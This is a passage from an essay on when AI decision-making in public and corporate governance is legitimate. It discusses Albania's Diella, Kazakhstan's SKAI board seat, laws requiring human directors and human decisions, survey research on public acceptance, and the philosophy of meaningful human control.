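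One reply is that a machine cannot be anyone's superior. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the philosopher Niko Kolodny analyses the complaint as being about inferiority to another person. A farmer who lost her land in a fair lottery would not be inferior to the lottery. Perhaps, then, people who were all equally subject to a program that nobody controlled would not be inferior to anyone.

Somebody owns the planning system, chooses its settings and collects the profits, so machine rule is open to the objection from inequality. If nobody controlled the system, the community would still lose some of its self-government. Lazar describes a person who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. She directs her own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. A region that followed an uncontrolled planner would be in her position.

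Existing procedures are also unequal. A hearing on a weekday morning favours the company's lawyers over a farmer with cows to milk, and a rich landowner can afford an appeal that a poor one can't. An electricity company could fairly argue that a system that treated every acre alike would be an improvement. Lazar accepts that legitimacy comes in degrees, so a machine doesn't have to be compared with a perfect democracy. But the farmers can campaign for evening hearings and legal aid, and they would need a similar way to change the system's rules.

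### Freedom from uncontrolled power

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit calls this domination. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he argues that the state can take a farmer's land without dominating her if citizens share equally in controlling the state. She should then be able to see an unwelcome decision as bad luck rather than the work of a will hostile to people like her.

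This "tough luck" test is useful for judging a planning system. If the line crosses her field because the valley is narrow there, and would have crossed it whoever owned it, she has had bad luck. But suppose the system has learned from past projects that owners in poor districts rarely sue. Because lawsuits cause costly delays, a system that minimises cost might send line after line through those districts. The poor would then keep losing land because of their weakness, even though nobody intended to harm them.

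Pettit's demand may be too strong. Lazar rejects it because he thinks eliminating every possibility of interference is impossible and trying to would be undesirable. He would rather reduce the risk. On his view of liberty, a farmer might be freer under a reliable, well-constrained system than under a council that takes bribes. For Pettit, the system's reliability is like the master's kindness, and the farmer's freedom depends on whether she and her fellow citizens can stop the system.

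Human institutions often fail Pettit's test as well. A supreme court's ruling may be final for the people in the case, and a minister with a large majority may face little resistance for years. Societies limit such power by dividing it, requiring its holders to give reasons, and replacing them. A grid planner that the company can switch off and the regulator can overrule is still subject to such limits, unlike the imagined superintelligence that Rost judged to fail on domination for structural reasons.

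### Central banks and other expert bodies

Democracies already let unelected experts make large decisions. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets the interest rate, which changes the mortgage payments of millions of people. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the government defines the goal, currently 2% inflation, and the committee's nine members vote on how to reach it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write an open letter explaining why and what the Bank will do. When inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, the public could see that the Bank had missed its target, whether or not they accepted its explanation.

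The conditions on the committee's authority suggest what a planning system would have to match.

| Condition | Monetary Policy Committee | Planning system |
|---|---|---|
| Limited mandate | The government sets the target, and can take the decision back in extreme circumstances | Can meet this for aims that people can state as numbers |
| Published reasons | The Bank publishes minutes and votes | Can publish data and tests for every route, but its written reasons may not be what produced the choice |
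| Testimony | Members of Parliament question the committee | Can answer questions, but has no career or reputation to lose if it misleads |
| Dismissal | Terms end, and the Bank can remove unfit members with the finance minister's consent | Easy to switch off, but perhaps hard to do without |

A machine might meet the first condition better than a committee, because contracting software can block any payment above a limit, while a committee can argue about what its mandate means. Testimony is harder, because questioning a governor is partly meant to make her defend her decisions in public and live with the consequences. A person would have to testify for the system, and would need enough knowledge of it and control over it to answer honestly.

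Dismissing an autonomous system takes more than switching it off. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) analyse AI as an agent to which a government delegates work. They warn that an office may lose the staff who could take the work back, and that vendors often dictate the terms that the government, as principal, is supposed to set. If the electricity company had let its planners go, it might replace a failed system with the same vendor's next version, which could have the same faults.

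Voters would also want a say in the values that vendors build into their models. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes that citizens draft a set of principles and that the law require developers to train any leading model for their country on them. Abiri presents this as a thought experiment and assumes that such training works. The model's general values would then come from the public, but he grants that even transparent principles leave the reasoning behind a particular decision obscure. A farmer, for example, could know that the model was trained to respect rural communities and still not know why it chose her field.

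Central banks are also a better model for some decisions than for others. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislatures should insulate an agency from politics only if they can give it a clear goal, the public's preferences about that goal are fairly settled, and the agency will not have to make major choices about who gains and loses. Interest rates shift money between savers and borrowers, so even central banks do not fully meet the last condition. Choosing a route meets it far less well, because the route determines who loses a home. The comparison therefore supports delegating decisions such as the timing of maintenance more strongly than delegating compulsory purchase.

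### Private owners and their products

A baker can let software choose which breads she sells without a public vote, because she is risking her own money and her customers can go elsewhere. Lazar holds that all power needs justification but accepts that some is easy to justify. If Bob loves Alice and she doesn't love him, she has power over him, but whom she loves is her own business. The baker's choice of products is also her own, so she can let software make it without showing that anyone else is obliged to accept the result.

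An owner's permission extends only as far as her property rights. She can let software spend her own money, but she can let it spend a lender's only within the agreed terms. A manager who makes the same decision for shareholders is using other people's property. Property also gives its owner some power over others. The legal philosopher Morris Cohen pointed out in *Property and Sovereignty* (1927) that the right to exclude people from what they need is a means of making them do what the owner wants. The owner of a bakery on a street with five others has little of this power, but the owner of the only mill in a valley has much more.

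What makes this authority legitimate also changes when production harms people outside the deal, such as a factory's neighbours. Lazar observes that a person cannot consent to harm on behalf of others, so the factory's customers cannot accept its smoke for the family next door. Whether a person or a program chose the product, the factory needs permission from a body that can protect the family. Software may make this body's job harder, because if it changes the factory's products every week, emissions could change faster than inspectors can measure them.

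Market power and dependence matter because consent means little without a reasonable alternative. A small supplier facing a large retailer's negotiating software may not have one. The US Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Nine firms controlled all fourteen of Chicago's grain warehouses and agreed prices among themselves, and farmers across the Midwest depended on them. The Court allowed the state to cap what the warehouses charged, so the owners kept their property but could no longer set the terms alone.

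A dominant company can make its decisions fairer by allowing appeals. Meta, for instance, set up an Oversight Board that reviews some of its decisions about what people may post. Abiri argues that this can help justify how Meta moderates speech, but cannot justify Meta having so much power over speech. Similarly, if a retailer let suppliers appeal its software's decisions, they would be treated more fairly but remain just as dependent on the retailer. A regulator or a competing buyer might help them more than a better appeals process.

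Employees are also subject to a private owner's authority. When Luna, the agent running a shop in San Francisco, sets a roster, the staff have to follow it or risk their jobs. They agreed to work there, but that agreement justifies less if they would struggle to find other work. The shop's choice of candles needs very little justification, but its decisions about dismissal need rules, reasons and a person workers can appeal to.

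### What people say they would accept

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, asked 572 people about having the EU budget set by politicians alone, by AI alone, or by politicians choosing among AI suggestions. Respondents thought politicians alone were the most open to citizens' influence, but they rated the quality of the process and the results about the same when politicians chose among AI suggestions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of such research, reports that respondents consistently saw decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

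The study most similar to the transmission line case is about where to build wind turbines. In *With AI through the energy crisis*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) asked 1,205 German citizens to judge siting decisions made either by officials alone or by officials with AI support. Officials alone scored slightly higher on input legitimacy. The researchers detected no difference in throughput or output legitimacy, and describing energy supply as a security threat did not measurably change the comparison. They did not test a system that chose the sites alone. They submitted the paper in January 2024, so the answers predate today's AI.

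A national sample also contains few people who would live beside the turbines. Lünich and colleagues cite survey evidence that half of Germans accept onshore wind farms in general, but only 35% accept one within 500 metres of their home. If attitudes to the decision-maker follow the same pattern, the farmers on the route may be much less comfortable with AI support than the average citizen.

Wuttke and colleagues asked 1,198 people in Britain to read descriptions of tax administration, welfare claims and bail assessments. In some descriptions people did the work, and in others AI did it more efficiently. Some of the AI descriptions also included a warning that the government could become dependent on the AI, that the AI's decisions would be hard to challenge, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

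| Description | Feeling of lost control (1 to 7) | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 | – |
| AI with benefits | about 4.50 | +0.25 |
| AI with benefits, hard to challenge | 5.36 | +0.84 |
| AI with benefits, opaque | 5.43 | +0.88 |
| AI with benefits, creating dependence | 5.43 | +0.89 |

Reading about the benefits alone raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, even though people felt they were losing control. Each warning lowered trust below the level for human officials, and between 66% and 71% of those who read one wanted less AI in government. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success", since efficient systems may spread until people notice what they have given up. However, nobody in the experiment read a warning about human officials, who can also be secretive and hard to challenge. The results therefore show that these risks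 worry people, but not that the same faults would worry them less in human officials.

People may also accept a decision more readily without any change to the decision. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's experiences of a policy issue and a display presents them alongside predicted support for each policy. In an experiment with 181 participants, those who used the display rated decisions as more legitimate, even though every decision went against their stated preferences. This could help a community accept a fair decision that some members dislike, but it could also help a company win acceptance for an unfair one, for instance by presenting the farmers with moving accounts from families who cannot pay their electricity bills.

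Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, criticise theorists who confuse legitimacy with public acceptance. Abiri, by contrast, uses the word for the belief that power is rightful, to explain why people cooperate with some authorities and resist others. Both uses are reasonable as long as they are kept separate. Perceived legitimacy helps predict whether the line will face lawsuits and blockades. Acceptance by well-informed people who are free to refuse is also some evidence that a procedure is fair. But people can accept an authority out of habit, fear or ignorance, and they can reject a fair one out of prejudice. Even if 90% of the region's customers approved of letting the system choose the route, nearly all of them would be people whose homes were not on that route.

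## What the law says, and the cases of an AI minister and an AI board member

In the autumn of 2025, Albania's prime minister presented a chatbot as a member of his cabinet, and Kazakhstan's state investment fund gave an AI system a vote on its board. Opponents in both countries objected that only a human could hold such a position. Albania's Constitutional Court and Kazakhstan's financial regulator have since responded to this objection.

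### Diella's title and its work

Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) launched Diella in January 2025 to help people use the government's website, e-Albania. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would join his cabinet and award all public tenders, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025). He promised tenders "100% free of corruption". Firstpost reported that ministries would hand over the awarding of tenders step by step, but the government did not disclose how much human oversight there would be.

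The legal documents provided for much less. The president's decrees appointing Rama and his cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". The government therefore had to use Rama's speaking time to play a video of Diella's avatar in parliament, according to Koha's *“Diella” speaks in the Assembly*. El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that Diella has no ministry building, staff or budget.

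A year after the announcement, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) found that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. The head of the procurement agency told BIRN that the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications, El País reports. Diella was actually being used on the website. In a video released in November 2026, the government used the avatar to claim more than 3 million interactions with citizens and help with over 160,000 documents, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

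Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating AKSHI, the agency that built and still runs Diella. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Tirana Times reports that the authorities put the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest. By August 2026, prosecutors had charged both of them but had not indicted anyone. The suspect tenders do not include Diella's own development, and there is no sign that anyone used the platform for fraud. The case still weakens Rama's argument for the system, because the people who write a chatbot's specifications and control its data might take bribes even if the chatbot has no use for them.

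On 17 November 2026, Rama presented a new procurement model and announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. According to Albeu, he said that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning". Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and that Diella would keep a file on each business so that bidders no longer had to collect paperwork. The model gave AI a smaller role than Rama had promised fourteen months earlier, when he said a machine would award every contract, but he still expected the two systems to gain much more control over tenders.

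### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine opposition deputies asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given Rama responsibilities with no basis in the constitution or statute. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

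The judges did not decide whether a chatbot may be a minister, because they found that they had no jurisdiction. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints the court's notice, which considers three possible grounds:

- The court can review general rules, but these clauses applied only to Rama.
- It can settle disputes between state bodies over their powers, but the deputies had not lost any power of their own.
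- It can check whether an office-holder is eligible, but Diella does not hold a constitutional office.

The deputies had argued that Diella lacked the qualities a minister needs. In their last finding, the judges agreed that it was a program with no legal capacity, and concluded that the eligibility rules for ministers therefore did not apply to it, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). The ruling thus left the decrees in force without confirming that they were constitutional.

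Two judges dissented. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports that they argued a minister must be a natural person (a human being) who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image. This objection has some force even if the title has no legal effect, because officials may be slower to question the choice of a winning bid if they believe a minister made it than if they see it as a computer's output.

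The majority also limited what governments may do with AI. They wrote that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. Public bodies need a clear legal basis for using AI, human oversight, and a way to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). Responsibility stays with the body or official that holds the power by law.

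On this reasoning, if a roads agency let Diella choose a contractor, the agency would have made the award and would have to defend it. That partly answers a complaint reported by El País that the government never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions. But a losing bidder would still have to find out which official had the power, and whether that official had looked at the bids.

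### SKAI's vote

Samruk-Kazyna owns much of Kazakhstan's energy and transport industry, including the national grid operator. In October 2025, it gave a board seat to SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence). The fund said this would reduce the influence of the "human factor" and provide accurate, independent analysis, according to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*.

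SKAI gives an opinion on each agenda item and then votes. A manager at the fund later told a government briefing that SKAI had taken part in six meetings with three to seven items each, or 18 to 42 votes. It had voted in favour on practically all of them, as had the other directors, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*.

If the other directors were going to approve an item anyway, SKAI's vote changed nothing. Its opinions may have mattered more, for example if managers rewrote a weak proposal because they expected SKAI to criticise it. But the votes would not show whether this happened. To measure SKAI's influence, the fund would have to record what the directors thought before and after reading its opinions.

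An association of minority shareholders asked Kazakhstan's financial regulator whether the appointment was legal. The regulator said that Article 54 of the law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to be directors, with no exception for state-owned companies, according to a reply the association published in January 2026. It added that an independent director needs professional judgment, personal responsibility and fiduciary responsibility, which is a legal duty to put the company's interests first. SKAI's independence is also doubtful because the government owns the fund and a government ministry owns the model that SKAI runs on.

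The near-unanimous votes have kept this legal problem from mattering much. If a nine-member board approved a pipeline by five votes to four, with SKAI in the majority, discarding SKAI's vote would leave a tie, and opponents of the pipeline would have a good reason to go to court. When all nine members agree, the board can discard SKAI's vote without changing the result, so the seat is least open to challenge then.

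The regulator's reply did not itself remove SKAI, and TASS reported that the fund's website still listed it among the leadership. It is unclear whether SKAI still votes. At the start of December 2026, Kemelova (2026) reported in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* that the fund had a new head. According to Ак Жайык's *Работу руководства «Самрук-Қазына» проверят до 31 марта 2027 года по поручению Токаева*, the president also ordered a reform of the fund and a review of its performance by 31 March 2027, with an emphasis on introducing AI.

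SKAI could lose its board seat and still gain influence, because the rule on directors does not cover software that drafts an investment proposal before the board sees it. The fund also uses the name SKAI for a wider set of AI assistants that work on purchasing, finance, investment and other tasks. In January 2026, the fund's head at the time expected AI to take part in 70% of management decisions within two years, according to Profit.kz's *Қазақстанда ЖИ-шешімдерді өндірістік процестерге белсенді енгізуде*.

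### Why directors have to be people

Many countries have a rule like Kazakhstan's, though the details differ:

| Jurisdiction | Who may be a director |
|---|---|
| Delaware (General Corporation Law, section 141) | Natural persons only |
| United Kingdom (Companies Act 2006, section 155) | At least one director must be a natural person |
| Germany (Stock Corporation Act, sections 76 and 100) | Only natural persons with full legal capacity, on both the management and the supervisory board |

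British law lets one company serve as a director of another, but this does not extend to software. A company is a legal person that can own property and pay damages, whereas a program is neither a natural nor a legal person.

The usual reason for these rules is that directors owe duties to the company and can be penalized for breaking them. A court can order a careless director to pay compensation, and a British court can ban an unfit one from running companies for up to 15 years. Neither penalty would deter SKAI. The legal scholars Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson argue in *Outsourcing the Board* (2018) that the law should let professional firms serve as boards, because a firm also has money and a reputation to lose. If they are right, a board can be answerable without a human director. A firm could use software for most of the board's work, but the firm itself would hold the seat and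 pay for any mistakes, and its owners would have to accept that risk.

A gap in American law may let software control other kinds of business. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, Shawn Bayern (2015) describes how someone might put software in charge of a limited liability company, whose owners can largely write its internal rules. The founder signs an agreement that the company will do whatever the program determines, then withdraws, leaving the company with no members. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, Matthew Scherer (2019) disputes this reading of the law and doubts that courts would accept it. Even if the scheme works, the program controls only that company's property and contracts.

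None of these rules stops human directors from taking a machine's advice. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. The statute refers to a "person" with expertise, so directors may need an engineer to vouch for a report produced by software. Directors also have to inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found that directors had been grossly negligent when they approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute presentation and without reading the contract.

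British directors also have a statutory duty to exercise independent judgment. The electricity company's directors could follow their system's advice to build the line, and might be careless to ignore a good forecast, but they could not agree beforehand to approve whatever it selected. Company law therefore keeps formal authority with people, although the software may still gain much of the real authority.

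### Passing on public powers

When Parliament gives a minister the power to take land or award a contract, she cannot always let someone else use it, but English courts accept that ministers need officials to act for them. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food company objected that a civil servant rather than the minister had decided to requisition its factory. The Court of Appeal held that the official's decision counted as the minister's own, because the minister answers to Parliament for what officials do.

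This principle does not clearly cover software, which is not an official. Parliament has sometimes filled the gap by statute. Under section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, a computer may make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. These decisions have legal force only because Parliament allowed them. No general rule provides for similar delegation of decisions about power lines.

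Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities issue a fully automated decision if a law permits it and the authority has no discretion. A program could therefore calculate a fee from a fixed table, but a person would have to choose the route for a power line, because that involves weighing homes, landscapes and costs.

Requiring a human decision can also harm the person it seems to protect. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to let him settle his debt without paying further interest. He paid, and the tax office then demanded the interest. Two of the three judges sided with the tax office, reasoning that there had been no decision to cancel the interest because no official had reached that conclusion. The dissenting judge thought the law should adapt, since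 governments increasingly make decisions by machine. A farmer who received an automated letter promising to move a tower could face the same problem.

American federal law also reserves some work for government employees. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 requires agencies to list the activities that private firms could take over. The list excludes any function so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must perform it, including decisions that commit the government to a contract or require value judgments. The Act is about private contractors, not AI, but the same reasoning would count against a system that both compared bids and decided how much a cleaner plan was worth.

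### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them similarly seriously. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their views and contest the decision.

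The scope of Article 22 depends on how courts read the word "solely". In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a German agency calculated credit scores for banks, which made the final decisions on loans. The EU's Court of Justice held that the score itself was an automated decision if a bank relied heavily on it. An organisation therefore cannot always avoid Article 22 by having a person give final approval.

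Even so, the article would not cover most of the decisions discussed here. It protects individuals, so a construction company that lost a tender to a rival could not use it. The electricity company's choice between the line and the gas plant rests mainly on regional forecasts, and may not count as a decision about any particular person. The article would apply much more clearly to an order to take one farmer's land at a price set by software. Britain kept the article after leaving the EU, but loosened it in 2025 to allow more automated decisions as long as people can challenge them.

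Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, reject its output, stop the system and watch for automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output). Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

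These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them just before then. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes electricity, but only where AI serves as a "safety component" in managing and operating the supply. The preamble gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure. Software that detects an overloaded line and protects it might therefore be high-risk, but software that decides whether to build the line probably isn't. Public procurement is not on the list. Decisions about dismissing workers are on it, so if Luna, the agent that recommended firing a shop assistant in San Francisco, did the same in the EU, its owners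 would need trained overseers. The law might not require any for a planning system that chose which 50 households to displace.

Article 14 also does not set out who has the right to decide, so a company could meet all the article's requirements and still have no legal power to cross a farm.

### Could American law accept a machine's decision?

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the law professors Cary Coglianese and David Lehr consider government agencies that use machine learning to decide individual cases or even to make rules. They conclude that careful use can satisfy the main requirements of US constitutional and administrative law.

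When Congress delegates power to an agency, it has to provide an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Courts have accepted phrases as vague as "the public interest". Coglianese and Lehr point out that a learning algorithm needs a far more exact instruction, because its programmers have to state mathematically what it should maximise or minimise. Courts are also wary of delegations of public power to private companies, which may use it for their own benefit, but an algorithm has no interests of its own.

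The Constitution also requires due process, meaning a fair procedure before the government takes someone's liberty or property. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh how much the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce mistakes, and what it would cost the government. Coglianese and Lehr argue that an accurate algorithm could do well on this test. If a machine wrongly refused 2% of claims and officials wrongly refused 6%, using the machine would spare 40 in every 1,000 claimants a wrongful refusal.

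Danielle Citron gave a much less favourable account of automated government in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She describes how programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into the code of Colorado's benefits system, in effect changing state policy without a vote, a public consultation or anyone intending to. People who lost benefits often could not find out why. Citron proposes that agencies record the rules behind each decision, test their software publicly, and train hearing officers not to defer to the computer.

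Citron's evidence also reveals a weakness in the *Mathews* test. Suppose a coding error costs each of 10,000 people $200, and finding it would take a $50,000 investigation. A court considering one person's case would weigh that $50,000 against $200, even though the investigation would save $2 million across all the cases. Human officials misread rules too, but a program repeats the same error in every case until somebody corrects the code.

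These two positions are closer than they look. Colorado's system followed rules that programmers had written by hand, whereas Coglianese and Lehr discuss systems that learn from data. They also expect agencies to test their algorithms and disclose enough about them, so the practical disagreement is over whether agencies will do this. Houston's school district, for example, used scores from a private company's secret formula when deciding which teachers to dismiss. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no way to check their scores. The district then settled and agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers while the scores could not be verified.

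In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq asks whether people should have a general right to have a human decide. He considers whether such a right would make decisions more accurate, give people a better chance to take part and hear reasons, ensure the state treats them as individuals, or prevent harm to others. He finds that none of these aims justifies a general right, partly because human officials often fail in the same ways. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce and which would address errors, discrimination and privacy.

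In statistics, a forecast is well calibrated if events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. The electricity company could test its cost forecasts this way. But calibration cannot show how much a displaced household's loss should count, so it cannot settle the choice between the line and the gas plant. Huq confines machine decisions to questions that suit prediction, and this may not be one of them.

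The argument about delegation has a similar limit. Coglianese and Lehr had in mind an agency that chooses its algorithm's objective and can state it to a court. The planning agents of Lee and colleagues use language models that a vendor has already trained on objectives the electricity company never chose. The company can still set the carbon ceiling and the value of a home as numbers and defend them to a judge. But if it only tells the system to "keep supply reliable at a fair price", perhaps no one could tell the judge what objective the system followed.

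## What meaningful human control requires

The laws of many countries reserve decisions for people, but people can make them with very different degrees of care. One director of the electricity company may study the forecasts for a month before approving the transmission line, while another with the same formal authority approves it after reading the first page of a summary. People who say only the first director is in control often have in mind some version of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons.

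### A phrase from the weapons debate

Article 36, a British group that campaigns on arms control, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, according to Calvert's *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025). The group was concerned about weapons that, once launched, select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments soon adopted the idea. Denmark, for example, declared that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control.

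The phrase "meaningful human control" probably appealed to governments partly because they could support it without agreeing on what it required. The philosopher Peter Asaro thinks that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The researcher Mark Roorda thinks that NATO's procedures for choosing targets can be enough, even if nobody takes part at the moment of attack. Both could call their view meaningful human control. UN negotiators later used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which left the same question open. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the talks asked whether people could exercise such control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target. According to a United Nations transcript, a Turkish delegate said that references to control set no new legal standard and did not require constant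 direct control.

In September 2026 the expert group finished a report affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But the final text dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Those terms would have given some idea of what control involves.

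A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, and the expert group will recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

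### Guidance control

Philosophers have tried to define "meaningful human control" more exactly than the diplomats have. The best-known attempt, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), starts from the older question of when a person is responsible for what she does.

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, such as upbringing and brain chemistry, as long as they have "guidance control". This is a useful starting point for thinking about machines because, if responsibility depended on a special human power outside the chain of causes, handing any choice to a machine might end that responsibility.

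Guidance control places two conditions on the process that leads to an action. First, the process must respond to reasons. A man with agoraphobia may see someone collapse in the street, know that he ought to help, and still be unable to leave his house. He lacks guidance control because he can't act even on a strong reason. Second, the process must be the person's own. The person has to see that it affects the world and that others may hold her to account for the effects. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin part of her way of deciding, so she can't blame it for the result. A victim of brainwashing has not taken responsibility in this way for the process behind her actions.

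Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both conditions to machines by treating a machine as part of the decision-making process. When the electricity company uses software to choose a route, the decision involves directors, engineers and a program, so the conditions apply to all of them together.

### Tracking

The first condition for meaningful human control is "tracking". The system has to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would have acted differently if they had been different.

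The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you are watching a tennis final that Federer is about to win, and you leave the room to make coffee. Rain stops play, the broadcaster shows last year's final instead, and you return in time to see Federer win that one. He later wins the real match. Your belief that he is the champion is true, and you have good grounds for it, but you don't know it, because you would believe it even if he had lost the real match.

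A machine can also be right for the wrong reason. In one well-known example, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow, because most of its wolf pictures had snow in them. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a planning system might route lines around villages, apparently to spare people's homes, when it is really avoiding expensive land. That system would route lines through villages where land is cheap.

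The company can test for this by changing one thing at a time and watching the result:

| Change | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| A survey finds a school on the route | Move the line, or report the problem |
| The regulator lowers the carbon price from $80 to $40 a tonne | Switch from the line to the gas plant |
| Someone lists the two candidates in the opposite order | Select the same candidate as before |

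The system need not respond correctly every time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the required reliability vary with the setting, and expect a healthcare robot to respond better to a person's distress than a robot in a shop. The people in charge can also simplify the system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists. The electricity company could similarly restrict its system to land beside motorways where nobody lives.

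### Tracing

The second condition becomes "tracing". A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving. With machines, responsibility can trace back to people other than the operator. A pilot ought to check that her plane's collision-avoidance system will let her do her duty in an emergency, but she can't take it apart, so she relies on engineers and inspectors. If they did their work badly, responsibility for a crash may trace back to them.

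Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects.

The same person must understand both the system's flaws and their own responsibility for its mistakes. Suppose the vendor's programmers know the planning system underestimates floods but assume the company's directors will check its results. The directors expect the public to blame them for any mistake, but they think the flood estimates are sound. The system is then outside meaningful human control, even though nobody has acted in bad faith.

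### The "approve" button

Suppose a director has to approve every project the system selects, and she receives forty projects, each with a one-page summary, and approves them all. If she would have approved any projects put in front of her, her approval doesn't contribute to tracking, because her reasons make no difference to the outcome. It doesn't contribute to tracing either if she doesn't know what the system leaves out and assumes the engineers are responsible for those omissions. Signed approval forms can't show how common this behaviour is, but experiments on reviewers can.

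Someone else might still keep the system under control. Nobody approves each instruction from the Texas dispatch program, but it responds when a plant fails or a line becomes congested, and people who understand it set its rules and watch the results. If those people also accept responsibility for it, the program can meet both conditions.

Calvert describes three arrangements from the weapons debate that could also suit a power company. People can confine a system to set limits, watch it and intervene when necessary, or keep every critical decision for themselves, which is the only arrangement that requires human approval each time.

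Tracking and tracing can also come apart, as four cases at the electricity company illustrate:

| | Someone understands the system and answers for it | Nobody does both |
|---|---|---|
| **The system responds to the right reasons** | It schedules tree-cutting under the power lines, and the engineer who set its rules handles complaints | It weighs homes as the regulator wants, but nobody knows why or expects to answer if it stops |
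| **It does not** | It sometimes ignores the regulator's figure for homes, and the chief engineer knows this and accepts the blame | It underestimates floods, and the directors and programmers each rely on the other |

Only the tree-cutting system is under meaningful human control. The chief engineer's honesty is admirable, but it doesn't make the planner respond to the value of a home.

### Turning the conditions into a design

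Tracking and tracing are too abstract to give an engineer much guidance. In *Meaningful Human Control* (2022), Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four more practical properties:

- The system has an explicit domain of morally significant situations in which it may operate. The company's planner might handle routes over empty land but stop when one reaches a home or a cemetery.
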